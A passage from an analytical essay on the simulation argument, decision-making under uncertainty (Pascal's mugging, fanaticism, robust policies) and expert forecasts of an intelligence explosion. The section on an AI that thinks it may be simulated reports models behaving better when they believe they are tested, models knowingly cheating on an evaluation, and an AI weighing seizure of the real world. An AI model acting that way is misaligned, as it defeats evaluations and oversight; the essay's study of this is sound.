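Now let F be the share of N that consists of simulated planets at our own stage, shortly before their inhabitants would spread into space. For every original planet there are then F × N ÷ E simulated ones. Tomasik assumes that these simulations end early, because a simulated planet-sized computer would need at least a planet-sized real computer to run it. Far-future work therefore succeeds only on the original planet, while near-term work helps people on all of them. Dividing by the number of planets, 1 + F × N ÷ E, gives

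far ÷ near = T × D ÷ (E ÷ N + F)

If the future is large, E ÷ N is tiny compared with F, so the result is close to T × D ÷ F, which does not depend on N. Doubling the size of the future doubles what the originals can achieve, but it also doubles the number of simulated people who make the same choice and achieve nothing by it.

Tomasik sets T at 10,000, D at one thousandth and F at one millionth. With those values, the advantage of far-future work changes with the size of the future as follows:

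| Size of the future (N ÷ E) | Simulated planets per original | Advantage if nobody runs simulations | Advantage with simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.001 | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| A million | 1 | 10 million | 5 million |
| 10^12 | 1 million | 10^13 | 10 million |
| 10^30 | 10^24 | 10^31 | 10 million |

So by his numbers, far-future work is still about ten million times as valuable. He calls this difference several orders of magnitude and stresses that it is far smaller than people who ignore simulations would think.

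He acknowledges that the inputs are guesses. For D, he supposes he might be 75% confident that a near-term action helps more than it harms, but only 53% confident for a far-future one, which makes the net benefit roughly a tenth as large. He then divides by another 100 because later generations, or AI systems with other values, may undo what we do. T would be 10,000 if one ten-thousandth of future experience were 100 million times as intense as ours. For F, he supposes that one ten-thousandth of future experience belongs to ancestor simulations, and that 1% of those cover the period just before a civilization spreads into space.

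The guesses for T and D matter more than the guess for F. With T × D at 10, far-future work comes out ahead by a factor of ten even if F is 1, its highest possible value. Near-term work can come out ahead only if we have much less influence over the far future than Tomasik supposes, or if future experience matters much less. If T is 1, the advantage of far-future work drops to a factor of 1,000, and it disappears if D is also a millionth instead of a thousandth. Neither change is absurd, and nobody has a record of attempts to influence events millions of years ahead from which to estimate D.

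A deeper difficulty concerns people who doubt that such simulations will ever exist. Someone who assigns a one-third probability to being simulated might say that far-future work has a two-thirds chance of mattering, and so keeps two-thirds of its value. If the future is 10^30 times the size of the present, far-future work then keeps almost all of its uncapped advantage. Tomasik answers that we should think of ourselves as all our copies at once, because whatever one of them decides, the others decide too. If there is even a 1% chance of a world full of simulations, the value of near-term work then includes what an astronomical number of copies would do in that world. The advantage of far-future work rises a hundredfold, from ten million to a billion, but it stays capped.

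The cap therefore depends on counting what all the copies achieve. Adlam objects that such counting only reflects whom we care about. This objection is weaker here than it was for bets, because someone who wants to do good has a reason to care about the people every copy helps. But counting this way also requires the copies to decide together. People who think they should count only what their own action causes can reject the cap without making an arithmetic mistake.

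### Trying to keep the simulation running

Tomasik asked how much good we can do if we are simulated, while the economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, asked how to look after ourselves. Hanson reasoned that any chance of being simulated should somewhat influence decisions whose consequences would differ in a simulation. To guess what simulators want, he looked at why people make simulations now, and concluded that entertainment might account for the vast majority.

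In one of Hanson's examples, somebody in the future orders a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium. It lasts one night and includes only the people in the building. A guest who knew this would want nobody to leave and everyone to have fun, and would have no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would include neither. We don't know anything so specific about our own situation, but Hanson thought that the possibilities favor similar behavior on average. If we might be simulated, all else equal we should live more for today, care less about others, take part in pivotal events, be entertaining, and keep famous people interested in us.

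The weakest piece of advice is to care less about others, because it assumes that most of the people we could help are crude imitations. Tomasik replies that it may be hard to fake our friends without simulating them, and that the same may be true of their friends, so simulating everybody could be easiest. A civilization that simulated one chosen person many times would also be much rarer than one that simulated all kinds of people.

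In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Greene (2018) considers simulators with a different purpose, research. Historians who wanted to know what caused the First World War would have to simulate the period many times with small changes, whereas somebody who only wanted to watch it could run it once. Greene thinks we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment. Simulations within simulations would interfere with such research because they all depend on the original computer. Programmers today usually end runaway programs, and simulators might do the same to a simulation that began running its own.

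Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to run millions of simulations of her own past. To stop the simulations from multiplying, the program ends any in which the simulated Margaret starts it. Margaret longs to see the results, but her simulated counterparts have the same reasons as she does. If she decides to start the program, they probably do too, and she is almost certainly one of them, so her simulation will end. If she decides not to, the original Margaret probably refrained as well, so there are probably no simulations.

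Decision theorists disagree about such cases. If she should treat her choice as evidence about her situation, she should leave the program alone. If she should consider only the choice's effects, she may never reach a stable decision, because the surer she is that she will refrain, the safer it looks to go ahead. Greene thinks she should refrain and conclude that she is an original, and that humanity may be in much the same position. Harris's argument that cautious civilizations would not run simulations leads to the same conclusion.

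Looking for evidence that we are simulated could be dangerous too. Physicists have proposed checking high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a computer simulation. Greene compares such tests with playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. A good simulation could hide the grid, so we would learn little from failing to find one. Discovering a grid could change the course of history, spoil the simulation as a historical experiment and give the simulators a reason to stop it. Greene adds that nobody would run a particle collider with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the rewards were extreme.

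Little of this applies to ordinary AI development. Greene argues that even a giant computer running billions of happy agents needs a limited and predictable amount of computation, while ancestor simulations can multiply without limit. The warning does apply to some of the ways Saad suggests using simulations to reduce risk, such as running many variations of the twenty-first century to see how often nuclear war breaks out. It hardly applies to another, which is confining a powerful AI to a virtual world to test it before release.

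Anyone trying to please the simulators also has to know what they want, and guesses about this conflict. Hanson thought that they would prefer worlds that resemble their own past, so we should want ours to look as if it will produce rich and powerful descendants, which seems to favour pressing on with AI. In a reply on a mailing list, *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Bostrom thought it quite likely that simulators would often end a simulation when it became posthuman, because it would then need more computing power. That seems to favour delay. IEET's *Turchin et al Publish New Paper on the Simulation's Termination Risk* (2019) describes a "singularity simulation", in which a future AI simulates its own origin and ends the simulation once it has its answer. We do not know what the answer would be, so we cannot tell how to postpone it.

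### Being alive at a pivotal moment

Some people think our position in history is evidence that we are simulated. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* argues that if we are not simulated, you would be very unlikely to be involved in AI, since at least 100 billion people have lived and almost none of them were. It argues that your involvement is likely if we are simulated, because simulators would be interested in the people who were there when AI arrived. *Our Reality* similarly argues that living just before the singularity would be a strange coincidence unless somebody had a reason to simulate this particular period.

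Suppose that one original person in 100,000 works on AI, but one simulated person in 100 does. Learning that you work on AI should then multiply the odds that you are simulated by 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI work is much more common among simulated people. Its rarity among original people adds little, because almost any detailed description of a life fits very few people. Very few of the 100 billion original people were Florentine bankers, but that gave a Florentine banker no reason to conclude that he was simulated.

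Carlsmith doesn't see how the argument is supposed to work. The indifference principle treats everyone with human experiences as one group, so an American president and a janitor in Des Moines should have about the same credence in being simulated, even if simulators make many more copies of presidents.

A defender could answer by dividing the group. If every original president has 1,000 simulated counterparts and every original janitor has ten, the president should be 99.9% confident of being simulated and the janitor only 91%. That reply is fair if we know the numbers, but if we are originals, nobody has simulated us yet, and if we are simulated, we have never met the simulators. We infer what would interest simulators from what interests us, and people who work on AI find this period fascinating.

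Even if the argument succeeds, it should not change decisions much. Tomasik assumed that only 1% of ancestor simulations cover a period like ours. If all of them did, the advantage of far-future work would still be a factor of 100,000, down from ten million.

### An AI that thinks it may be simulated

An AI system has more reason than we do to suspect that its surroundings are artificial, because developers test such systems in made-up environments. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how this suspicion might restrain a powerful AI, an effect he called "anthropic capture". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) summarises the idea that an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be simulated could behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

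The possibility of being in a simulation gives an AI a strong reason to behave well only if its goals are modest. Suppose that an AI can get at most 100 units of whatever it wants, that behaving well means giving up one unit, and that it thinks there is a 10% chance it is in a simulation where only good behaviour is rewarded. If it behaves well, it gets 99 units either way. If it doesn't, it has a 90% chance of getting 100, an average of 90, so it behaves well. Now suppose that it could get a billion units by seizing control of the real world, while simulators could still give it only 100. A 10% chance of being in a simulation would then no longer be enough to restrain it.

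Experiments with current models show a similar effect on a small scale. Habdank cites stress tests in which Anthropic's Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. In other experiments, awareness of being tested caused models to take fewer covert actions. But the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 were also in an evaluation, and they knowingly broke rules to cheat on their tasks. A system that expects a reward for its score has a reason to cheat, so believing that it is being watched helps only if it also understands what the watcher wants.

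Habdank tries to supply that idea with "Simulation Theology", a constructed worldview he proposes giving to AI systems. In it, somebody runs our universe for the sake of human experience, sees everything, and would have no use for the simulation, or any AI in it, without humanity. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, and concedes that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive to it. He also points out that believing we live in a simulation does not by itself make anyone kinder, since Hanson saw in it a reason to care less about others. Developers who relied on anthropic capture would be trusting a powerful system to guess its simulators' wishes correctly, when people have not agreed on what those wishes are.

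### Which way the implications point

The simulation argument leaves most of the case for paying attention to AI intact. By Tomasik's figures, work on the far future still has a very large advantage, and influencing advanced AI is one of the main ways to do it. The argument also raises a concern about suffering inside simulations, which would matter whether or not we are simulated ourselves. Saad estimates that if conscious simulations become feasible, there is about a 40% chance that people will run large numbers of them without realizing the simulations are conscious.

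The possibility that our world will end early is a reason to give more weight to near-term benefits, but not necessarily to favour other causes over AI. An AI disaster in the next twenty years would harm people who are alive now, and preventing it would help them in every simulation that lasts that long. Work whose benefits would arrive only after thousands of years, however, loses value. People who worry about AI for the sake of those alive today therefore have little to reconsider, but anyone whose whole case rests on the 10^52 people who might one day live can no longer make that case just by citing a larger number.

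Several other considerations largely cancel out. If almost all civilizations die before they can run simulations, we are probably not simulated, but our chance of a vast future is also poor. If simulated people cannot be conscious, we are not simulated, but a future populated mostly by digital minds would also contain much less that matters. Guesses about the simulators' wishes give reasons both to hurry AI and to delay it. Greene's warning is more specific, but it concerns ancestor simulations, which nobody can run yet. There is already a good reason to be careful with them, because the people inside would live through history's wars and famines again.

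## When an uncertain scenario should change what is done

Two people can agree on how likely a disaster is and still disagree about whether to prepare for it, because they use different rules for turning probabilities into decisions. Tomasik compared near-term and far-future work by multiplying the value of outcomes by their probabilities, a method many people reject when the probabilities are very small.

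An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A country grows almost all its food from one variety of wheat. Scientists abroad have found a new fungus that might destroy the crop within ten years, at a cost of $100 billion. The government could remove the danger completely by switching to a resistant variety now, which would cost $2 billion. Some advisers put the risk at 0.01%, because one in 10,000 new strains of fungus has ruined a staple crop. Others consider only strains that have already overcome the defences of a related variety. One in ten of those went on to ruin a crop, so they put the risk at 10%.

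### Expected value

Under the expected value rule, the government should replace the seed if $100 billion times the probability of the disaster is more than $2 billion, which means a probability above 2%.

| Probability of the disaster | Expected loss if the government does nothing | Net benefit of replacing the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | −$1.99 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
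| 2% | $2 billion | 0 |
| 5% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $8 billion |

The two groups of advisers give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. If the government thinks each group is equally likely to be right, its own probability should be the average of 0.01% and 10%, or about 5%, and it should replace the seed. Even if it gives the pessimists only a one-in-five chance of being right, the weighted average is just over 2%. The government can therefore have good reason to replace the seed even if it thinks the pessimists are probably wrong.

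The geometric mean of the two figures, the square root of their product, is only about 0.3%, and at that probability the government should leave the seed alone. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warned that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disagreed about whether the geometric mean was the right default. For the wheat decision, the simple average is correct if the two figures are rival hypotheses about the risk, because an even chance of a 10% risk is already a 5% risk. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining several people's readings of the same evidence, because one careless high guess could dominate a simple average.

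### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The best-known objection to expected value reasoning is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more the next day. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times as much, Pascal believes him much less. The mugger then claims magical powers that can produce any amount of happiness, and Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

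Everything in the story is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, where the reward for believing in God is eternal happiness. The trick works because Pascal states his probability before the mugger chooses the reward. Pascal could resist by lowering the probability as the promise grows, as he did when the mugger offered money. If he thought every tenfold increase in the promise made it at least ten times less credible, the expected gain would never rise. But such a rapid fall is hard to justify when the mugger's powers, if real, have no limit.

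An official could use the same trick with the wheat by claiming there is one chance in 10^20 that losing the crop would stop humanity from ever settling other planets, where 10^30 people would otherwise have lived. On that claim, replacing the seed would save ten billion lives in expectation, and it would no longer matter whether the risk to the crop was 0.01% or 10%.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any sure benefit, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Anyone who maximises expected value on the usual assumptions has to fund the research, even if its chance of success is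 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid chasing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, since it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. But after 693 trades the ticket will probably fail, and after 50,000 its chance of working is below one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night. To avoid this, you must either refuse some trade, however large the next prize, or deny that if A is better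 than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

One way to justify refusing a gamble on a tiny chance of enormous value is to cap value, so that extra happiness adds less and less as the total approaches the cap. But that total includes the happiness of people in ancient Egypt, so whether a gamble is worth taking today could depend on how well they lived, which seems absurd. Another way is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. A tiny difference in probability can then decide whether a risk counts in full or is ignored. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism must often leave two options unranked, even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

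Russell (2021) examined the arguments from remote events and from what we would conclude if we learned more in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against objections by Russell and others in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. The dispute is still open, and every possible resolution has drawbacks. The government can decide about the wheat without settling the dispute.

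### Why a 5% risk is not a Pascal case

According to Carlsmith, the journalist Dylan Matthews accused people who focus on existential risks, such as human extinction, of falling for a Pascal's mugging. The accusation is fair if they rely on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, but it does not apply to everyone who worries about AI.

In the wheat case, a 5% (one in 20) risk justifies spending $2 billion even if the disaster would cost only half as much as expected, and the argument doesn't depend on 10^30 future people. A government that paid to remove 20 such separate risks would spend $40 billion and avoid an average loss of $100 billion. By contrast, someone who gave Pascal's mugger a wallet every day would wait about 27 trillion years, on average, for him to keep his promise.

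In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) points out that it is hard to find a rule that counts against mainstream projects for the long-term future without also counting against wearing seatbelts, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. He also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

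Intuition is a poor guide to which risks are small enough to ignore. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. They treated 1% risks much as most of us treat the mugger's promise, although a 1% chance is 100 trillion times the chance that he will keep it.

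But an action against a 5% risk can have much less than a 5% chance of mattering. The government's purchase has the full 5% chance because it removes the whole danger. A farmer who replaces the seed in one field may have a chance of one in a billion. Balfour (2021) uses this difference in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect it. One person deciding whether to work on AI safety may therefore be closer to a Pascal case than a government is. But EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, which few people call a mugging even though one person's chance of changing the result is also tiny.

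### What "extraordinary evidence" means

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity hypothesis because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Probability theory makes this precise. The odds of a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who begins with 0.01% credence that the fungus will ruin the crop needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to reach 50%, but only about 200 to reach 2%, where replacing the seed becomes worthwhile. Evidence can therefore justify acting against the fungus even when it falls far short of showing that the fungus will strike.

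The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" adds nothing if the speaker has no reason for starting with a low probability. "Extraordinary" then just means "I give this a low prior". Someone who starts at 5% can reply that the claim is not extraordinary and use 5% instead, without any new evidence.

A reason is usually a comparison with other cases. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky looked for comparisons that might justify his first reaction in 2021, that predictions of world-changing AI were too wild. He was defending a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important one in history. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so an average century has at best a one-in-1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below one in 10 million. But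 if the most important century is the one that launches a civilization that spreads through the galaxy, and this will happen within the next 1,000 centuries, the chance for ours is again about one in 1,000.

Raising a probability from one in 10 million to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million, while starting from one in 1,000 takes a ratio of only about 180. The burden of proof depends heavily on the comparison, and people can choose the comparison that suits them. A report that Karnofsky cites based its estimate only on how long and how hard people had tried to build general AI without success, not on the length of history. Its best guess for success by 2100 was 20%. Someone who started there would need a ratio of only 8 to reach Karnofsky's figure of about two-thirds.

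Thorstad gives reasons for a low prior, including how rarely very fast growth lasts, so his version of the slogan has substance. But people who, like Karnofsky, see economic history as mostly accelerating growth will give the claim a higher prior. Recent events also affect the prior. In a discussion of *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one participant replied to a sceptic that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in a decade when AI has just made extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously.

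### Multiplying steps and counting routes

People often estimate the probability of a complicated scenario by breaking it into steps. Suppose the fungus can ruin the crop only if it survives the winter abroad, blows across the border, infects the main variety, resists fungicides and spreads faster than farmers can replant. If each step has a 40% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the government should not replace the seed.

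Each step's probability has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened, because earlier steps can make later ones more likely. For example, a fungus hardy enough to survive the winter may also be unusually good at resisting fungicides. If the first of five steps has a 40% chance and each later one has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is almost 10%. Someone who estimates each step as if the others had not happened will usually get too low a figure.

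Karnofsky put the chance of developing AI this century that could automate the work of advancing science and technology at about two-thirds. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If both happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced humans could create a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives at least a one-in-six chance of the whole sequence.

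Critics can add steps to such chains. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, suggests that AI might pass whatever test forecasters set for general intelligence without changing the world very much, or that the dangers of superintelligence might come much later than the first systems above human level. These are good reasons for doubt, but Karnofsky already allows for them in his second step. Someone who shares them should lower that 50% rather than add a separate step, which would count the same doubt twice.

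The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one route and forget the other routes. The fungus might also arrive on imported seed, or a harmless local strain might become dangerous. If these two routes and the wind each have a 1% chance and are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, which is above the 2% threshold even though no single route is. Similarly, showing that better software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion does not show that AI will never far surpass people, because growing computing power might still make that happen.

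### Probabilities nobody can check

All these calculations need a starting probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a usable one for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can count accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can combine physics with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a huge one, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, and in one tournament the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from skilled forecasters.

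They also argue that we cannot use a good track record to decide whom to trust, because the usual scores barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating rare risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each must make about a hundred million forecasts before the perfect forecaster is 95% likely to have the better score.

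The number is so large because few of those questions are about rare events. Researchers could detect exaggeration much sooner on questions about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if her figures were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. The more serious problem is that a good record on floods or coups would not show that she could forecast the behaviour of superintelligent machines.

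Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to restrict what people do, not to forecasting itself. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. By this standard, the government could not force farmers to destroy their seed just because an adviser feels that the risk is 10%.

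Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, and argues that numbers help people find out where they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

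The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an event that would make the risk one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure they gave. The mistake is Hickman's, but it supports her point, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had only said "negligible" and "serious".

One reader of the original essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. The same question applies to inaction, because a government that ignores every estimate and leaves the seed alone is acting as if the risk were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that inaction is the right default when the alternative is to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable view about the legitimate use of power, but a much weaker reason to refuse to fund research.

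The other objection would apply even to a perfect forecast. Forecasters may put the risk at 0.1% because they expect the government to replace the seed, and a minister who sees that figure may decide there is no need to replace it. She needs to know the risk with and without the precaution. For AI, the risk without precautions is hard to define, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

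### From "if" to "then"

A careful estimate of a scenario's probability doesn't help if people forget it partway through the argument. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, found this mistake throughout the debate about nanotechnology and human enhancement. Someone begins with "if" and a remote possibility, describes a consequence that demands attention now, and ends up treating the possibility as certain. For example, if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. Once the "if" is dropped, people who doubt that the research will succeed are treated as already complicit in murder.

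A report on the fungus could make the same mistake if it began with "if the fungus arrives", discussed how to feed ten million hungry people, and ended by recommending $30 billion of grain stores. At a probability of 1%, the stores would repay their cost only if they were worth $3 trillion in a famine, which is 30 times the loss they are meant to prevent. Writers on the intelligence explosion can just as easily start from a model in which r is above 1, describe what a thousandfold rise in efficiency would do to the world, and forget that the estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

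Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce and should not be wasted on incredible futures while real technologies need attention. He criticized Bostrom's remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, so we should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of inferring from our uncertainty that both outcomes were equally likely. But Bostrom had claimed only that the possibility deserved consideration, and events over the past nineteen years have supported that claim. Thinking about a scenario also takes far fewer resources than acting on it, and is often the only way to find out whether it deserves more.

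Nordmann's comparison with global warming is more useful. He wrote that the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. The equivalent for AI is to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development before planning in detail for what comes after.

### Steps that pay off at many probabilities

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where the probabilities are in doubt. Roughly, it requires us to guard against a grave threat without waiting for proof. In its strongest form, it would require the government to replace the seed even at a risk of 0.01%. But the resistant variety might have some unknown weakness that could also cause a famine, so the same principle would forbid planting it. A weaker form only rules out using lack of proof as an excuse to reject measures that are worth their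 cost. This form is easier to accept, but someone still has to estimate whether the measures are worth it.

The government can often do better by looking for a third option. Suppose it could spend $100 million on inspectors and a small stock of resistant seed. If the fungus was going to strike, the inspectors would have an 80% chance of noticing in time, and the government would then spend the $2 billion. If they didn't notice in time, the country would lose the crop. The table shows the expected total cost of each option, assuming that the inspectors never raise a false alarm.

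| Probability of the disaster | Do nothing | Replace the seed now | Watch and prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $2 billion | $102 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $2 billion | $122 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $316 million |
| 5% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $1.18 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2.26 billion |

Watching and preparing is the cheapest option at any probability from about 0.13% to 8.8%. Outside that range, it is never more than $260 million worse than the best choice. Doing nothing could be $8 billion worse, and replacing the seed now could be almost $2 billion worse. The advisers could therefore agree to watch and prepare even if they disagree about the probability. A choice that does reasonably well across the whole range of estimates is called robust.

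Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind for AI, but they want each policy to help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The inspectors fail that test when the risk is 0.01%, because they cost $92 million more than doing nothing. They would pass if they also saved $100 million by catching other crop diseases. One reader added that a policy should help if the risk is high, which rules out measures too weak to matter in an emergency.

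Watching works because it lets the government put off the expensive decision until it knows more, a benefit economists call option value. That benefit shrinks if the warning is likely to come too late. If inspectors noticed the fungus in time in only 20% of cases, watching would be the best option only at probabilities between about 0.5% and 2.4%, and above that the government should replace the seed at once. A fast intelligence explosion would pose the same problem, because monitoring AI helps only if people still have time to act on what they find.

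### Declining to follow an argument

Each of these rules requires the person deciding to tell a good argument from a bad one. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, doubts that most people can. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and thought him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought them obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but could not all be true. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors, even when he could not answer an argument against them.

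He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and the arithmetic supports him. If false arguments in some field convince you as often as true ones, being convinced by an argument is not evidence that it is true, and your credence should not change. If true arguments convince you three times as often, a convincing one should raise a credence of 5% to about 14%, but a credence of 0.01% to only 0.03%. Alexander says he has never heard anyone coherently refute the simulation argument or Pascal's mugging, but he has also never met anyone who fully lives by them. He thinks this reluctance is commendable.

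You can keep your old credence and still have reason to act. A minister who cannot judge a scientist's argument about the fungus should keep her earlier estimate of the risk. If that estimate was already 3%, she should replace the seed. Alexander also admits that his attitude has a drawback. People who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

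Carlsmith describes people with the opposite temperament in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and careful reasoning. Ajeya Cotra has compared accepting ever stranger philosophical conclusions to riding a "train to crazy town", and some effective altruists pride themselves on not getting off. Carlsmith points out that this may lead them somewhere they don't expect. Someone who prioritizes the far future because they refuse to dismiss an argument for being weird cannot dismiss the simulation argument for being weird either, and that argument undermines the assumption that we live near the beginning of a vast future.

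Learned helplessness makes most sense when the argument itself is the only evidence. This is the case for the simulation argument, because nobody can count the simulated people in other civilizations. But AI companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research, so someone who distrusts clever reasoning about an intelligence explosion can wait for those measurements and then change their mind.

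## What experts and forecasters predicted, and how they have done

Researchers, professional forecasters and company leaders have made many forecasts about AI with a date or a number that could prove wrong, and enough of the dates have now passed to see how accurate the forecasts were. This only partly answers the complaint that no observation could count against an intelligence explosion, because most of the forecasts that have come due are about test scores and revenue, and very few are about AI speeding up its own development.

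### What AI researchers expected

In surveys run by AI Impacts since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked AI researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, better AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of the 2016 respondents put the chance above 60%, 21% thought it was about even, and half put it at 40% or less.

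Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. The median answer on the intelligence explosion was between 41% and 60%, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. In 2016, researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By 2023 that date had moved to 2047, and almost all of that change came after the 2022 survey. Researchers now expected capable machines much sooner but did not think an intelligence explosion much more likely, although the answer bands were 20 points wide and could hide a moderate change.

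The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, respondents gave it an even chance by 2116, almost 70 years later than for automating every task, though the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who named the year for a given probability expected machines to outdo people at every task in about 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for given years implied 34 years.

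The early forecasts held up well at first. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared what the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey had predicted for 32 milestones with what AI could do, and judged the predictions "just right" overall.

Surveys like these don't show why people answer as they do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people, and asked "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts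 about explosive growth because of technical limits, including at least 11 of the 20 who had named automated research as a top risk.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Academics described a culture of scepticism after decades of broken promises, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Both explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from them which group is right.

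The figure of 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of whom they had found through personal contacts and recommendations. Older surveys have similar problems. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that about 68% of respondents to the polls Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

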